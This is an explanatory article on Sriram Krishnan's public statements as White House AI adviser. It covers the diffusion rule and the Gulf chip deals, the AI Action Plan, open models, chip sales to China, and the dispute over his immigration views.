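# Sriram Krishnan's interviews and talks on AI policy while in the White House

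## Krishnan's job, the policies he defended and the dispute over foreign talent

Sriram Krishnan is an Indian-born American technology executive and investor who served as Senior White House Policy Advisor on Artificial Intelligence from January 2025 to 30 June 2026. He helped explain President Trump's AI policy to the public at conferences, on podcasts and on X. The policy favoured fast AI development at home with light regulation, and wide sales of American chips and models abroad. Critics challenged him most on chip exports and on the chance that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

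Krishnan came to the United States in 2007 to work at Microsoft, mostly on its cloud service Azure, and later held senior product jobs at Facebook, Snap, Yahoo and Twitter, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). He became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2021, and in 2023 he opened its London office, which invested mainly in crypto companies. The firm had helped finance Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. After the takeover, Krishnan spent time in Musk's "war room", as did David Sacks, the investor whom Trump later made his AI and crypto "czar". Krishnan later revealed that Sacks had recruited him to the administration, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials who move between business and government. Krishnan had announced in November 2024,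 before either man had a job offer from Trump, that he would leave Andreessen Horowitz.

### What an adviser can do

Trump placed Krishnan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to "help shape and coordinate AI policy across Government", according to the announcement quoted in American Kahani's *Trump Appoints Internet Entrepreneur Sriram Krishnan as Senior Policy Advisor*. The office can do little more than that. Dean Ball, who worked there as a senior AI adviser in 2025, said in an interview after he left, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that the office has no formal power, that it controls no budget, and that no important decision has to pass through it.

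The science office has informal influence. Ball had expected rank to matter but found that almost nobody cared about it below the top level. Influence came from being in the room when a chief of staff with a ten-day horizon needed an answer on a technical subject. It also came from drafting, because whoever "holds the pen" on a document chooses between agencies' contradictory edits. In late May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who also ran the National Security Council, reorganised the council, and much of its technology work passed to the science office by default. Ball thought this made the office stronger inside the White House and perhaps a little weaker in dealings with the big departments.

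Krishnan drew the most criticism over chip exports, but he was less directly responsible for them than a listener might have guessed. Ball had heard that White House staff under President Biden were heavily involved in writing the rules on AI chips. The Trump White House talked to the Commerce Department but generally left it to write its own rules. So when Krishnan told an audience which countries should get American chips, he was explaining and defending decisions that belonged to the president and the Commerce Secretary. His remarks are good evidence of how the administration reasoned, but weaker evidence of what a rule required on a given day.

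Krishnan's own influence on the policies is harder to establish. Trump said in December 2025 that without him "things on AI would not function well", and Brady (2026), in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, calls him instrumental in that month's executive order against state AI laws. A speaker's biography, the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*, describes him as a key architect of the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. Ball, however, says that he himself handled the drafting for the vast majority of the process. Ball has an interest in claiming credit, but his account of the drafting is specific, while "architect" is vague. It seems safe to say that Krishnan helped to write the plan, but not that it was mainly his work. In 2026 Krishnan joined the National Economic Council, another White House body that coordinates policy.

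### The policies behind the arguments

Krishnan repeatedly mentions two Biden-era measures when he describes what the administration undid. They were separate, but he later treated them as one.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, dealt with the development and use of AI inside the United States. It required companies training the most powerful models to report that work and their safety test results to the government, and it directed federal agencies to produce many reports and guidelines. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

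The diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, dealt with foreign sales of advanced AI chips. A small set of close allies could buy the chips almost freely, most other countries faced a ceiling on how many they could import, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, just before most of its requirements took effect. A company could object to the rule's ceilings without objecting to sharing safety tests, or the reverse.

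The diffusion rule was an export control, a legal limit on selling certain technology to other countries. Controls on advanced chips for China began more than two years before the rule and continued after it ended. Krishnan criticised the particular way the rule divided up countries, which doesn't imply that he opposed export controls in general.

Trump cancelled Biden's Executive Order 14110 in a batch of rescissions on 20 January, and a separate order three days later gave his advisers 180 days to write the AI Action Plan. Ball recalls a single order that did both. The plan is a strategy document with recommendations for agencies, and it has no legal force of its own.

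Preemption means federal law or action overrides state law on the same subject. It mattered because Congress had passed no general AI law while several states were writing their own. Krishnan argued that companies could not reasonably follow fifty sets of rules.

### Where he made the case

Krishnan's hosts differed a good deal in what they had at stake. Politico and Axios are news organisations. The Milken Institute is a think tank whose conferences draw large numbers of investors, the profession Krishnan came from, and it listed him as a speaker in both 2025 and 2026, the second time in another profile titled *Sriram Krishnan*. His dated appearances include these:

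| Date | Venue | Host | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | French government | US delegation with Vice President Vance; the promise of AI |
| May 2025 | Gulf visit ahead of Trump's trip | *New York Times* (reporters) | Spreading American AI abroad |
| September 2025 | AI & Tech Summit | Politico (reporters) | The race with China; state AI laws |
| September 2025 | AI+ Summit | Axios (reporters) | Market share as the measure of the race |
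| 2025 | Middle East and Africa Summit | Milken Institute (investor audience) | Listed speaker, as White House AI adviser |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Indian government | Member of the US delegation |
| 2026 | Global Conference | Milken Institute (investor audience) | Listed speaker, as White House AI adviser |
| About 1 July 2026, on leaving office | Newspaper interview | *Financial Times* (reporters) | Why Trump would resist heavy AI regulation |

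### The attack on his appointment

Before Krishnan had defended any of these policies, he was the subject of a political fight over immigration. Trump announced his appointment on 22 December 2024. Within days, activists on the right had found a post on X from the month before, in which Krishnan wrote that anything to "remove country caps for green cards / unlock skilled immigration" would be "huge". *What's the row over Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan's immigration views?*, published by the Indian news site The Federal, quotes the post.

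The law sets aside roughly 140,000 green cards, which give permanent residence, each year for workers and their families. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than seven percent of the total. Far more skilled workers apply from India than that share allows, so they wait for decades while applicants from smaller countries get through quickly. Removing the country caps would change who waits but would not, on its own, let more people in. The second half of Krishnan's sentence, "unlock skilled immigration", is vaguer and does sound like a wish for more of it, so his opponents had a real disagreement with him.

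One widely shared post asked, "Did any of yall vote for this Indian to run America?" The far-right activist Laura Loomer and the former congressman Matt Gaetz joined the opposition to Krishnan. Axios wrote that week that the backlash began with Krishnan's immigration views and quickly turned openly racist. The dispute grew into a wider quarrel among Trump's supporters when the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy posted about American cultural mediocrity.

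Some of the coverage also misstated his position, or at least went beyond the evidence. India Weekly wrote that he had been vocal about expanding the H-1B programme, the temporary visa that lets American employers hire foreign professionals, and that he wanted H-1B holders to be able to found companies. Axios found that he had not specifically commented on H-1B visas, despite claims to the contrary on social media. The post that started the dispute supports Axios's finding, since it mentions green cards and no other visa. Microsoft brought Krishnan himself to the United States on an L-1, which transfers staff within a company, rather than an H-1B, and he became a citizen in 2016.

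His defenders came from both parties. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, held him up as an example of American exceptionalism. Musk accused the critics of a "fixed pie" fallacy, the belief that the number of jobs is fixed, and DNA India quotes him on the "essentially infinite potential" for creating jobs and companies. That is an answer to workers who fear being replaced, at least in the long run, but not to cultural objections to immigration, which accounted for a good part of the anger.

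Sacks responded differently, and his response turned out to matter more. He praised the talent that wanted to come to America, but he also promised that Krishnan would "have no influence over US immigration policy," in a post that American Kahani reproduces. He extended the promise to the whole AI team. This was a sensible way to save the appointment, but it also meant that the White House's AI advisers had given up any say over foreign talent, one of the main inputs to AI, before they started work.

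### Talent policy once he was in office

*Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites estimates that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees outside the United States. Of the American companies on the *Forbes* list of promising AI start-ups, 60 percent had at least one immigrant co-founder. If the administration aimed to stay ahead of China, one would expect it to have a view on immigrant researchers and founders.

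The administration had several policies on foreign talent, and they conflicted. In September 2025 the White House imposed a one-time fee of $100,000 on new H-1B petitions. Nolan (2025), in *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee could choke off startups' access to AI talent*, reported the worry that large technology companies could absorb the cost and startups could not, which would work against the administration's goal of more competition in AI. The administration also proposed to weight the H-1B lottery by wage, ranking people against others in their own occupation. Kraus points out that a mid-career event planner who earns more than most event planners could therefore come out ahead of a junior AI engineer on a higher salary. Another proposal would cap student stays at four years, less than most doctorates take.

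The "Gold Card" offers faster green card approval to people who pay $1 million. The limits on each country still apply, so an Indian or Chinese buyer might pay and still wait for years. Roughly a third of elite AI researchers come from those two countries. Krishnan had complained about these limits in November 2024, and they were still in place a year later.

Trump himself was inconsistent about foreign workers. Although the fee stayed in place, he defended the need for them in a Fox News interview in November 2025, telling the host, Laura Ingraham, "You don't have certain talents, and people have to learn," as Fortune (2025) reported.

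The AI team mostly kept to Sacks's promise. At a July 2025 event called "Winning the AI Race", someone asked Michael Kratsios, who ran the science office, about the administration's philosophy on recruiting the world's best AI talent. Kratsios talked about the electricians and heating technicians who build data centres. Near the end he agreed that attracting top scientists was valuable, but he proposed no visa reform to do it. Kraus, writing two months after the H-1B fee, relies on Kratsios and Sacks for the AI team's position and cites nothing from Krishnan, whose appointment had started the argument. Krishnan's absence from Kraus's account is consistent with his keeping to the terms on which he got the job, but it is weak evidence, because he could still have raised the matter with an interviewer or in a meeting.

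Kraus may also overstate the damage. He concedes that early government data pointed to a milder fall in foreign students than some had predicted, and that there is a trade-off between the size of the American AI industry and the share of its jobs that go to people born in the country. The fight of December 2024 was a poor guide to the views of Trump's supporters. A 2024 Pew Research Center poll found that 71 percent of them favoured admitting more high-skilled immigrants.

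### His departure and the fund

Krishnan announced on X on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to The Jerusalem Post's *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post*, and wrote that he wanted to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" in AI. The administration was then seeking early access to the most advanced models. It was also considering whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, which South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) mentioned when reporting his exit. No public evidence links his decision to either. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his next project would be an outside institution focused on AI policy, and Sacks said that Krishnan would keep an outside role.

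By October the reported plan had changed. The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* cited three people who said Krishnan was raising around $500 million for a venture fund to invest in growth- and later-stage AI companies. *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, added that Krishnan would be the only general partner. The fund would back American companies, with a preference for national security and cybersecurity, and would use his policy background to find firms suited to working with the government, much as aerospace companies work with NASA. It was still in preparation, with university endowments among the possible backers and a first investment planned before the end of the year.

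These reports rely on unnamed sources, and there is no sign that Krishnan had a fund in mind while he was in office. But he came to the White House from a firm that invests in AI and, if the reports are right, left government to invest in AI again. Light regulation and government help with exports benefit the companies such investors own. This is a reason to check his arguments against the record, especially when he was speaking to people in the same business, though it doesn't make them wrong.

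## January to July 2025: exports to allies, open models and the AI Action Plan

### DeepSeek and the size of the American lead

Krishnan started working for the White House before he officially joined it. In late January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was causing alarm with R1, a free, open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. Someone called Krishnan and asked him to come and explain it, and he went in on a visitor's badge. He told this story in May 2025 to TBPN (2025), a daily live technology show, and again in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, a podcast interview with the lawyer John Quinn recorded on 28 July 2026, four weeks after Krishnan left government. In the later version, everyone up to the president wanted to know why the model was doing so well and whether DeepSeek could really work so cheaply.

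On TBPN, Krishnan praised DeepSeek's engineers for working around the limits of their hardware, but said there were questions about what they might have taken from others. He concluded America's lead was "pretty small". His evidence was that for a month or so R1 was perhaps the only reasoning model available apart from OpenAI's o1, though he warned twice that he might have this wrong.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, disagreed with the White House about nearly everything, but only slightly about this. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) he put DeepSeek four to six months behind the American leaders at its best moment, which is still a short gap. He blamed the panic partly on luck and marketing, saying that people misread DeepSeek's training costs and that OpenAI kept its best models behind a paywall.

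They disagreed more about what DeepSeek's success meant for export controls. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Slams US Chip Rules, Trump's AI Advisor Discusses Action Plan* (2025), broadcast on 21 May, Krishnan argued that if Biden's controls had worked, DeepSeek would not have appeared when it did. Mowshowitz pointed out in ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* that DeepSeek itself complained of being severely short of computing power. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because controls can slow a rival down without stopping it, and nobody can tell from one good model how good it would have been with more chips.

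Krishnan saw the small US lead as a reason to sign up other countries before China did, though it could also be a reason to keep every chip at home.

### Angry ambassadors in Paris

Krishnan first had a chance to talk about this abroad at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In the July 2026 interview he recalled that after Vice President Vance's speech he spent the whole day with ambassadors, many of them furious at the Biden administration. They told him that they were America's allies and that the administration would not sell them "something that a teenager in America can get access to". He did not name their countries.

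Some of them probably had a fair complaint. The diffusion rule put NATO members such as Poland and Portugal in its second tier, and even Mowshowitz, who defended the rule's purpose, thought several countries there belonged in the first. The example of the teenager is less convincing, because the rule restricted exports of advanced chips and of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. It didn't stop anyone in Warsaw from paying for ChatGPT, and the chip limits were a concern for data centre buyers rather than teenagers.

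In the same interview Krishnan said that Trump had rescinded "the executive order, which made it very hard for our allies" to get American technology. This is wrong. That order covered AI within the United States, and the new limits on sales to allies came from the diffusion rule of 13 January 2025, which CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) discussed the same day. Trump also cancelled the order on his first day back, so if it had been the obstacle, the ambassadors would already have had what they wanted by the time they met Krishnan. In May 2025 he had listed the order and the rule for Bloomberg as separate mistakes, so this looks like a slip of memory rather than a considered claim.

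In 2025 Krishnan told Bloomberg that under Biden it was "pretty much impossible" for allies to get advanced chips. It would have been fair to call the process slow and uncertain. The diffusion rule's ceilings never took full effect, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule days before the deadline, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The Gulf states did face restrictions under controls that the Biden administration had widened in 2023. But *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a programme that authorised exports to data centre operators whom the government had approved in advance.

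### The terms of the Gulf deals

The replacement for the diffusion rule was a series of deals with individual countries. In mid-May Krishnan travelled with Trump to the Gulf, where the United States signed what he called an AI acceleration partnership with the United Arab Emirates and agreed to large chip sales to Saudi Arabia. He and Sacks had led the negotiating team. On 19 May he went on TBPN to explain the UAE deal, and he described its terms like this:

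- The Emirates would pay for as much data centre capacity in the United States as they built at home, megawatt for megawatt, and this would be new money.
- American companies would own or run the vast majority of the chips. They did not have to be giants such as Microsoft, provided that they were American and accepted the security rules.
- Inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were, and other controls would stop people in "countries of concern" from using them over the internet.

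Just Security wrote that the administration had not yet disclosed crucial details of the deals and might not have settled them yet.

The campus planned for Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts of power. The researcher Lennart Heim, quoted by ChinaTalk, estimated that this could run up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other project announced by then. About a fifth of the chips going to the Emirates would belong to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that this gave G42 far more computing power than the diffusion rule would have allowed.

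Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow asked Krishnan why any of the data centres should be built in the Gulf. Krishnan answered that the matching investment would preserve America's lead. It would preserve the lead in gigawatts but reduce America's share of the total. Suppose America has 20 gigawatts of AI data centres and the Gulf has none. If a matched deal adds five gigawatts to each, America is still 20 ahead, but its share falls from 100 percent to 83. If American companies run four of the Gulf's five gigawatts, they still operate 97 percent of the total, which is presumably how Krishnan would count it. His critics would answer that the local government can cut the power to the data centres.

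Mowshowitz also questioned whether the matching investment would add anything. He argued that American technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could buy every advanced chip Nvidia could make. If so, Gulf money would not produce more chips, and each chip that went to Abu Dhabi would be one fewer for somebody else. The research firm SemiAnalysis defended the deals, partly because it thought financing was a real constraint and partly because the Gulf has plenty of electricity. Mowshowitz accepted that electricity was the one clearly valuable thing the Gulf offered, but he thought it absurd that America would sooner put a strategic asset there than reform its own permits and build power plants.

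Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked why an "America First" government would want to "offshore the infrastructure" behind a key technology. Krishnan's other answer to Ludlow was that if Washington turned the Gulf states away, "they're going to go look elsewhere", meaning to China. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, didn't believe it. He thought the Gulf's alternative to American chips was no chips, because Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could supply perhaps a tenth of what Washington was offering. Schneider was probably right about 2025, but Krishnan was thinking about the next decade, and Huawei might have a lot more to sell by then.

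### Could the chips reach China?

Krishnan's reply on smuggling was partly a joke. He told TBPN that the machines are huge and nobody is going to walk out with one under a T-shirt as if it were *Ocean's Eleven*. Sacks had made the same argument seriously, saying that AI supercomputers weigh two tons, so an auditor can visit and "count server racks".

The chips inside a heavy rack are light, worth tens of thousands of dollars each, and removable in minutes, so an auditor who counts racks can't tell whether the trays still hold the original chips. Inspectors are also scarce. Schneider recalled a former head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau telling him in 2022 that the bureau had two people in China to do site visits. The AI Action Plan, released two months after the Gulf trip, recommended that the government explore location checks on the chips themselves, so it seems to call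 for more than rack counts.

Mowshowitz worried more about remote access, since a Chinese company could rent time on chips that never leave Abu Dhabi. Sacks did not address this problem in his remark. Krishnan raised it in both interviews, but he only promised that the agreement would prevent it, without explaining how. That explanation matters because Mowshowitz wrote that he could accept a deal if America really controlled the chips and their use, if no better terms were available, and if the chips could not have been funded and powered elsewhere. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom he quotes, supposed that he would sign if he were president, but had very little confidence that this was right.

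Phenomenal World (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not license the Saudi purchases of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s until November 2025, six months after the trip.

### The lock-in argument

Krishnan's main reason for the deals was that they would tie the Gulf to America for decades. TBPN's John Coogan asked him exactly how the deals would stop a country from switching suppliers. Coogan said Nvidia's customers find it hard to leave because they have written so much code for its chips, but software developers switch between language models all the time.

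Krishnan conceded the point about developers, then borrowed from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to argue that each layer of technology builds on the one below. A country spends heavily on American chips and designs its power, networking and racks around them. Engineers tune models to run well on that hardware. Others write applications to suit those models, and developers at home and abroad build on the applications. After four or five years the country could in theory switch to another supplier's model, but Krishnan said it would be "really hard to change away", much as it is for a company that has used Windows and Office for twenty-three years.

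The argument is good for the bottom layer but weakens with each layer above it. People stayed with Windows because programs written for it did not run on anything else. Language models are easier to replace because they take and return ordinary text. Mowshowitz observed that a programmer can often switch from one to another by changing a few lines of code. American chips also don't require American models. DeepSeek's models run well on Nvidia hardware, so a Gulf state could buy everything Washington wanted to sell it and then offer its citizens a Chinese chatbot.

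Krishnan's account of what the Gulf wanted makes this more likely. He told TBPN that "the game is all about inference", which means running finished models rather than training new ones, though he said this was his own view and perhaps not the administration's. His hosts in the region talked about "token factories" that would serve hospitals, schools and oil refineries. A customer that only runs models has less invested in any one of them than a customer that has trained its own.

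The technology doesn't limit which models the chips can run, but the deal's contract terms could. If American companies operate most of the chips, they can decide which models to offer. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that the Gulf states were tied only as far as they had agreed to be.

Coogan's co-host, Jordi Hays, asked about Huawei and 5G. Huawei had sold cheap mobile network equipment around the world, and when Washington later pressed its allies to remove it, they found this slow and expensive. Krishnan said the comparison came up "every single day", but that in AI America was ahead from the start. Huawei is a better comparison than Windows because it involves installed physical equipment. It supports the claim that whoever sells the first data centres will be hard to displace, but it is little evidence of whose models will run in them.

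### The Action Plan's three aims

On Bloomberg, Krishnan previewed the AI Action Plan: fewer rules for companies, faster building of data centres and power, and "AI diplomacy" to get allies to choose American technology. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. It was 28 pages long and followed more than 10,000 public comments, according to Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, counted over 90 recommendations under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. These headings closely match Krishnan's preview, except that the preview did not include security.

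The plan's international section covers both selling technology to allies and denying it to China, and it calls for stricter enforcement of export controls. Krishnan told TBPN that the plan would have a "protect" side, but his example was the Gulf deal, which he said had got the buyers "hooked" on American AI. By September he had dropped the security half from his summary. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reports that he told a Politico conference the third aim was to make sure the world used the American stack.

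Krishnan described the plan accurately on infrastructure, which he summed up as "Build, baby, build". The plan proposed new exemptions from environmental review for data centres and the use of federal land for them. Mowshowitz had asked for this in May, when he complained that the administration's budget would cut support for nuclear power. It is also in tension with the Gulf deals, because America will need less of Abu Dhabi's power if it builds more at home.

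The plan partly fixed the weakness in the lock-in argument. It proposed that America export complete packages, and a country that bought everything in one would get American models too. Trump signed an order the same day to set up an export programme. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) listed the packages' contents: chips and servers, cloud services, models, security systems, and applications for uses such as farming and health care. He said in August that the programme was already "fielding proposals" from industry. But the following February, Axios' *Trump's CTO pushes plan to take U.S. AI abroad* (2026) reported that the administration still expected to ask for proposals.

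### Open models

Krishnan thought DeepSeek had also changed the argument about open-weight models. He said on TBPN that before R1, people in Washington thought publishing a model meant giving away American secrets. R1 proved to be "a great product that people want to use", he said, because they could build on it and modify it. He wanted an American open model "that just crushes", so that the world would not settle for one with "censorship and values from the PRC". He didn't mind whether it came from Meta, OpenAI or a start-up.

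In line with Krishnan's view, the AI Action Plan has a section on encouraging open models, though it leaves each developer to decide whether to publish. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted this section. IT Brew (2025) found experts who disliked other parts of the administration's programme but welcomed its support for open models.

Mowshowitz argued that a company that is behind loses little by publishing its model, but a leader that does so gives rivals its work for free and may make something dangerous available to everyone. Krishnan would presumably reply that the lead was too small to be worth protecting. His own case has a further problem, because open models may well spread American technology more widely, but they are a poor way to keep customers tied to it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and move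 it to another supplier's chips, which is why customers like it. A country that runs one is less dependent on America than a country that rents a closed model from OpenAI.

### "Woke AI" in government purchasing

On the day of the plan's release, Trump also signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Sacks and Krishnan designed, according to Axios (2025). The order carried out the plan's recommendation that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias.

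The order is narrower than its title suggests, since it covers only what the government buys and makes exceptions for national security. Under it, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. So a vendor could apparently sell an agency a slanted model if it disclosed the slant. But the order's opening section singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "destructive" ideologies, which is odd in an order that demands neutrality. Asad Ramzanali, who worked in the White House science office under Biden, told IT Brew that the government might have "mandated an ideological purity test" while trying to create neutrality.

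The budget office had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the order and took about three weeks longer. Its guidance requires agencies to determine whether a model meets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, December 2025).

In *Vetting of ideological bias in AI models in new Trump plan*, Nazzaro quotes a critic who warned that if the policy did shape American models, foreign customers would go elsewhere because they "won't want models shaped by a foreign government's whims". This objection bears directly on Krishnan's export policy, and he had made much the same argument against Chinese models on TBPN.

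## September to December 2025: market share, chips for China and state laws

Three interviews with Krishnan came out within a week in September 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan. Dasha Burns interviewed him at Politico's AI & Tech Summit on 16 September, and Dan Primack did so at the Axios AI+ Summit the next day. On 22 September the *Shawn Ryan Show*, a podcast hosted by a former Navy SEAL, released a conversation of nearly five hours that began with wrestling and turned to policy much later. At the two conferences Krishnan had to explain what winning the race with China would mean and why America should sell chips to a competitor.

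### "The metric is market share"

Krishnan told Primack that "the metric is market share". According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he meant the market share of the whole American AI stack, and that America would win if most of the world used it. He thought this mattered for economic dominance and national security. Axios (2025) also reported that he called the race a "business strategy".

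People who talk about a race with China rarely say what would count as winning, so Krishnan deserves some credit for naming a target he could miss, which is market share. Whether it is the right target depends on how one expects AI to develop. If AI is an ordinary industry, the company with the most customers earns the most money to spend on its next product. But market share won't matter much in the meantime to anyone who thinks the first country to build a vastly more capable system will win.

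Krishnan suggested measuring market share by counting tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. A token count measures use, whereas a chip count can include chips sitting idle in a warehouse. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* goes further and calls tokens "the language and currency of the new AI order". But market share measured in tokens can differ greatly from market share measured in chips or money.

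In an invented example, a country has 100 equally powerful AI chips, 90 of them American. Each month its people use 300 billion tokens from American models, at $4 per million, and 700 billion from Chinese open-weight models, at $1 per million.

| Measure | American | Chinese | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 700 billion | 30% |
| Spending on models | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | 63% |

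If every chip produces the same number of tokens, the ten Chinese chips produce only 100 billion. At least 600 billion of the Chinese models' tokens then come from American chips, and anyone comparing the two countries by token count has to decide which one to credit for them. Token counts also favour models that use more tokens per answer. A model that takes 5,000 tokens to reach an answer scores ten times as high as one that takes 500.

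### Counting Chinese models

Use of Chinese models is especially hard to measure because so many of them are open-weight, and a company that downloads one and runs it on its own machines doesn't have to tell anybody. CSIS notes that many American businesses are trying Chinese models on American cloud platforms, where an outsider could easily mistake the traffic for use of the American stack.

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. In July 2026 open-weight models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places there by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The venture capital firm Wing, in *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, puts the Chinese share of such traffic at 56 or 61 percent, depending on the method. It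 gives Anthropic about 15 percent and Meta, once the leading American publisher of open models, less than 1 percent.

These numbers don't give China's share of the world market. Developers who use OpenRouter tend to compare prices, and the count leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. It also leaves out private copies of open models, and counting those would probably raise the Chinese figure. Still, America was behind on this count, which is close to the measure Krishnan proposed.

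In July 2026, after Krishnan had left government, John Quinn asked him in the Law Disrupted interview whether America was really ahead. Krishnan used different evidence this time, asking which models Quinn and his clients used and which AI companies had the most capital. Quinn named Claude and OpenAI. Lawyers' choice of models and investors' funding are fair evidence of American strength in expensive models, but they are little help in judging the cheap models that account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter. Krishnan conceded that American open-weight models were "near the Chinese models, but probably not ahead".

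Market share also doesn't measure what ordinary Americans get from the AI race. At the Axios summit, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI's ability to replace workers was advancing quickly. Jacob Helberg, another White House adviser, said that the government would not need to step in even if AI displaced workers on a massive scale, because new jobs would appear as they did after the internet boom. Helberg may be right in the long run, but American companies could win every market abroad while workers who had lost their jobs to AI at home were still looking for new ones.

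The administration didn't always put market share first, either. In September 2025 Krishnan attended the signing of a US-British technology deal in which American firms pledged to invest more than $40 billion in Britain. According to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), Washington had paused its side of the deal by December because it wanted Britain to make concessions on food safety rules, online safety rules and taxes on digital services.

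### Should America sell chips to China?

Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within Biden-era export limits. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), it took personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to change Trump's mind. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal a "strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

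Amodei attacked the policy on the Axios stage a few hours before Krishnan spoke. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), he said that chips might be the only advantage America still had and that selling them to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Chinese companies would use even older chips to improve their models, which would then compete with American ones. If so, the sales would be self-defeating by Krishnan's own measure, market share, because America would gain it in chips but lose it in models. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells models in competition with the Chinese companies that would get the chips. Lisa Su, whose company AMD sells chips, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity in selling others abroad.

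Krishnan had answered the criticism at Politico the day before. "We're not giving them our best," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast, and China would not get the chips "in enough quantity" either. The exports were limited to the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, and excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. For scale, he pointed to Elon Musk, who had about 500,000 Blackwells and planned to have a million by early 2026. He told Primack that the sales would also take revenue from Huawei and so slow its development.

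These answers conflict because a few chips won't reduce Huawei's revenue much, and enough chips to hurt Huawei would also be a real help to Chinese AI companies. There may be a quantity in between that hurts Huawei more than it helps DeepSeek, but Krishnan would need to say roughly what it is. The word "older" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because, as Phenomenal World points out, the H20 is particularly good at inference, the use Krishnan had stressed in May.

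That same week, China's government told its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, which meant Nvidia could not win market share among them. Axios suggested that Beijing might have accepted Krishnan's argument about Huawei. Pride may also have been a factor, since Lutnick had angered Chinese officials by saying on television that America wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to its technology, a remark that recalled the opium trade.

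The administration also planned to take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Axios objected that if money helps Chinese companies build faster, it must help American ones too, and the White House was "taking cash off their balance sheets". On a billion dollars of sales, Nvidia would pay $150 million that it could have spent on research or lower prices. The payment might still make sense as a way to raise money or make the sales easier to defend politically, but it doesn't help market share.

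### Chip sales after 2025

Krishnan's description of the policy was out of date within months. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20 but a generation behind Blackwell. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A rule published in January 2026 let the Commerce Department consider applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

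By 11 May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) cites a congressional committee's report for the figures. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. The total is nearly as large as the million Blackwells Krishnan had cited to reassure his audience, although Musk's chips are more powerful and belong to one company.

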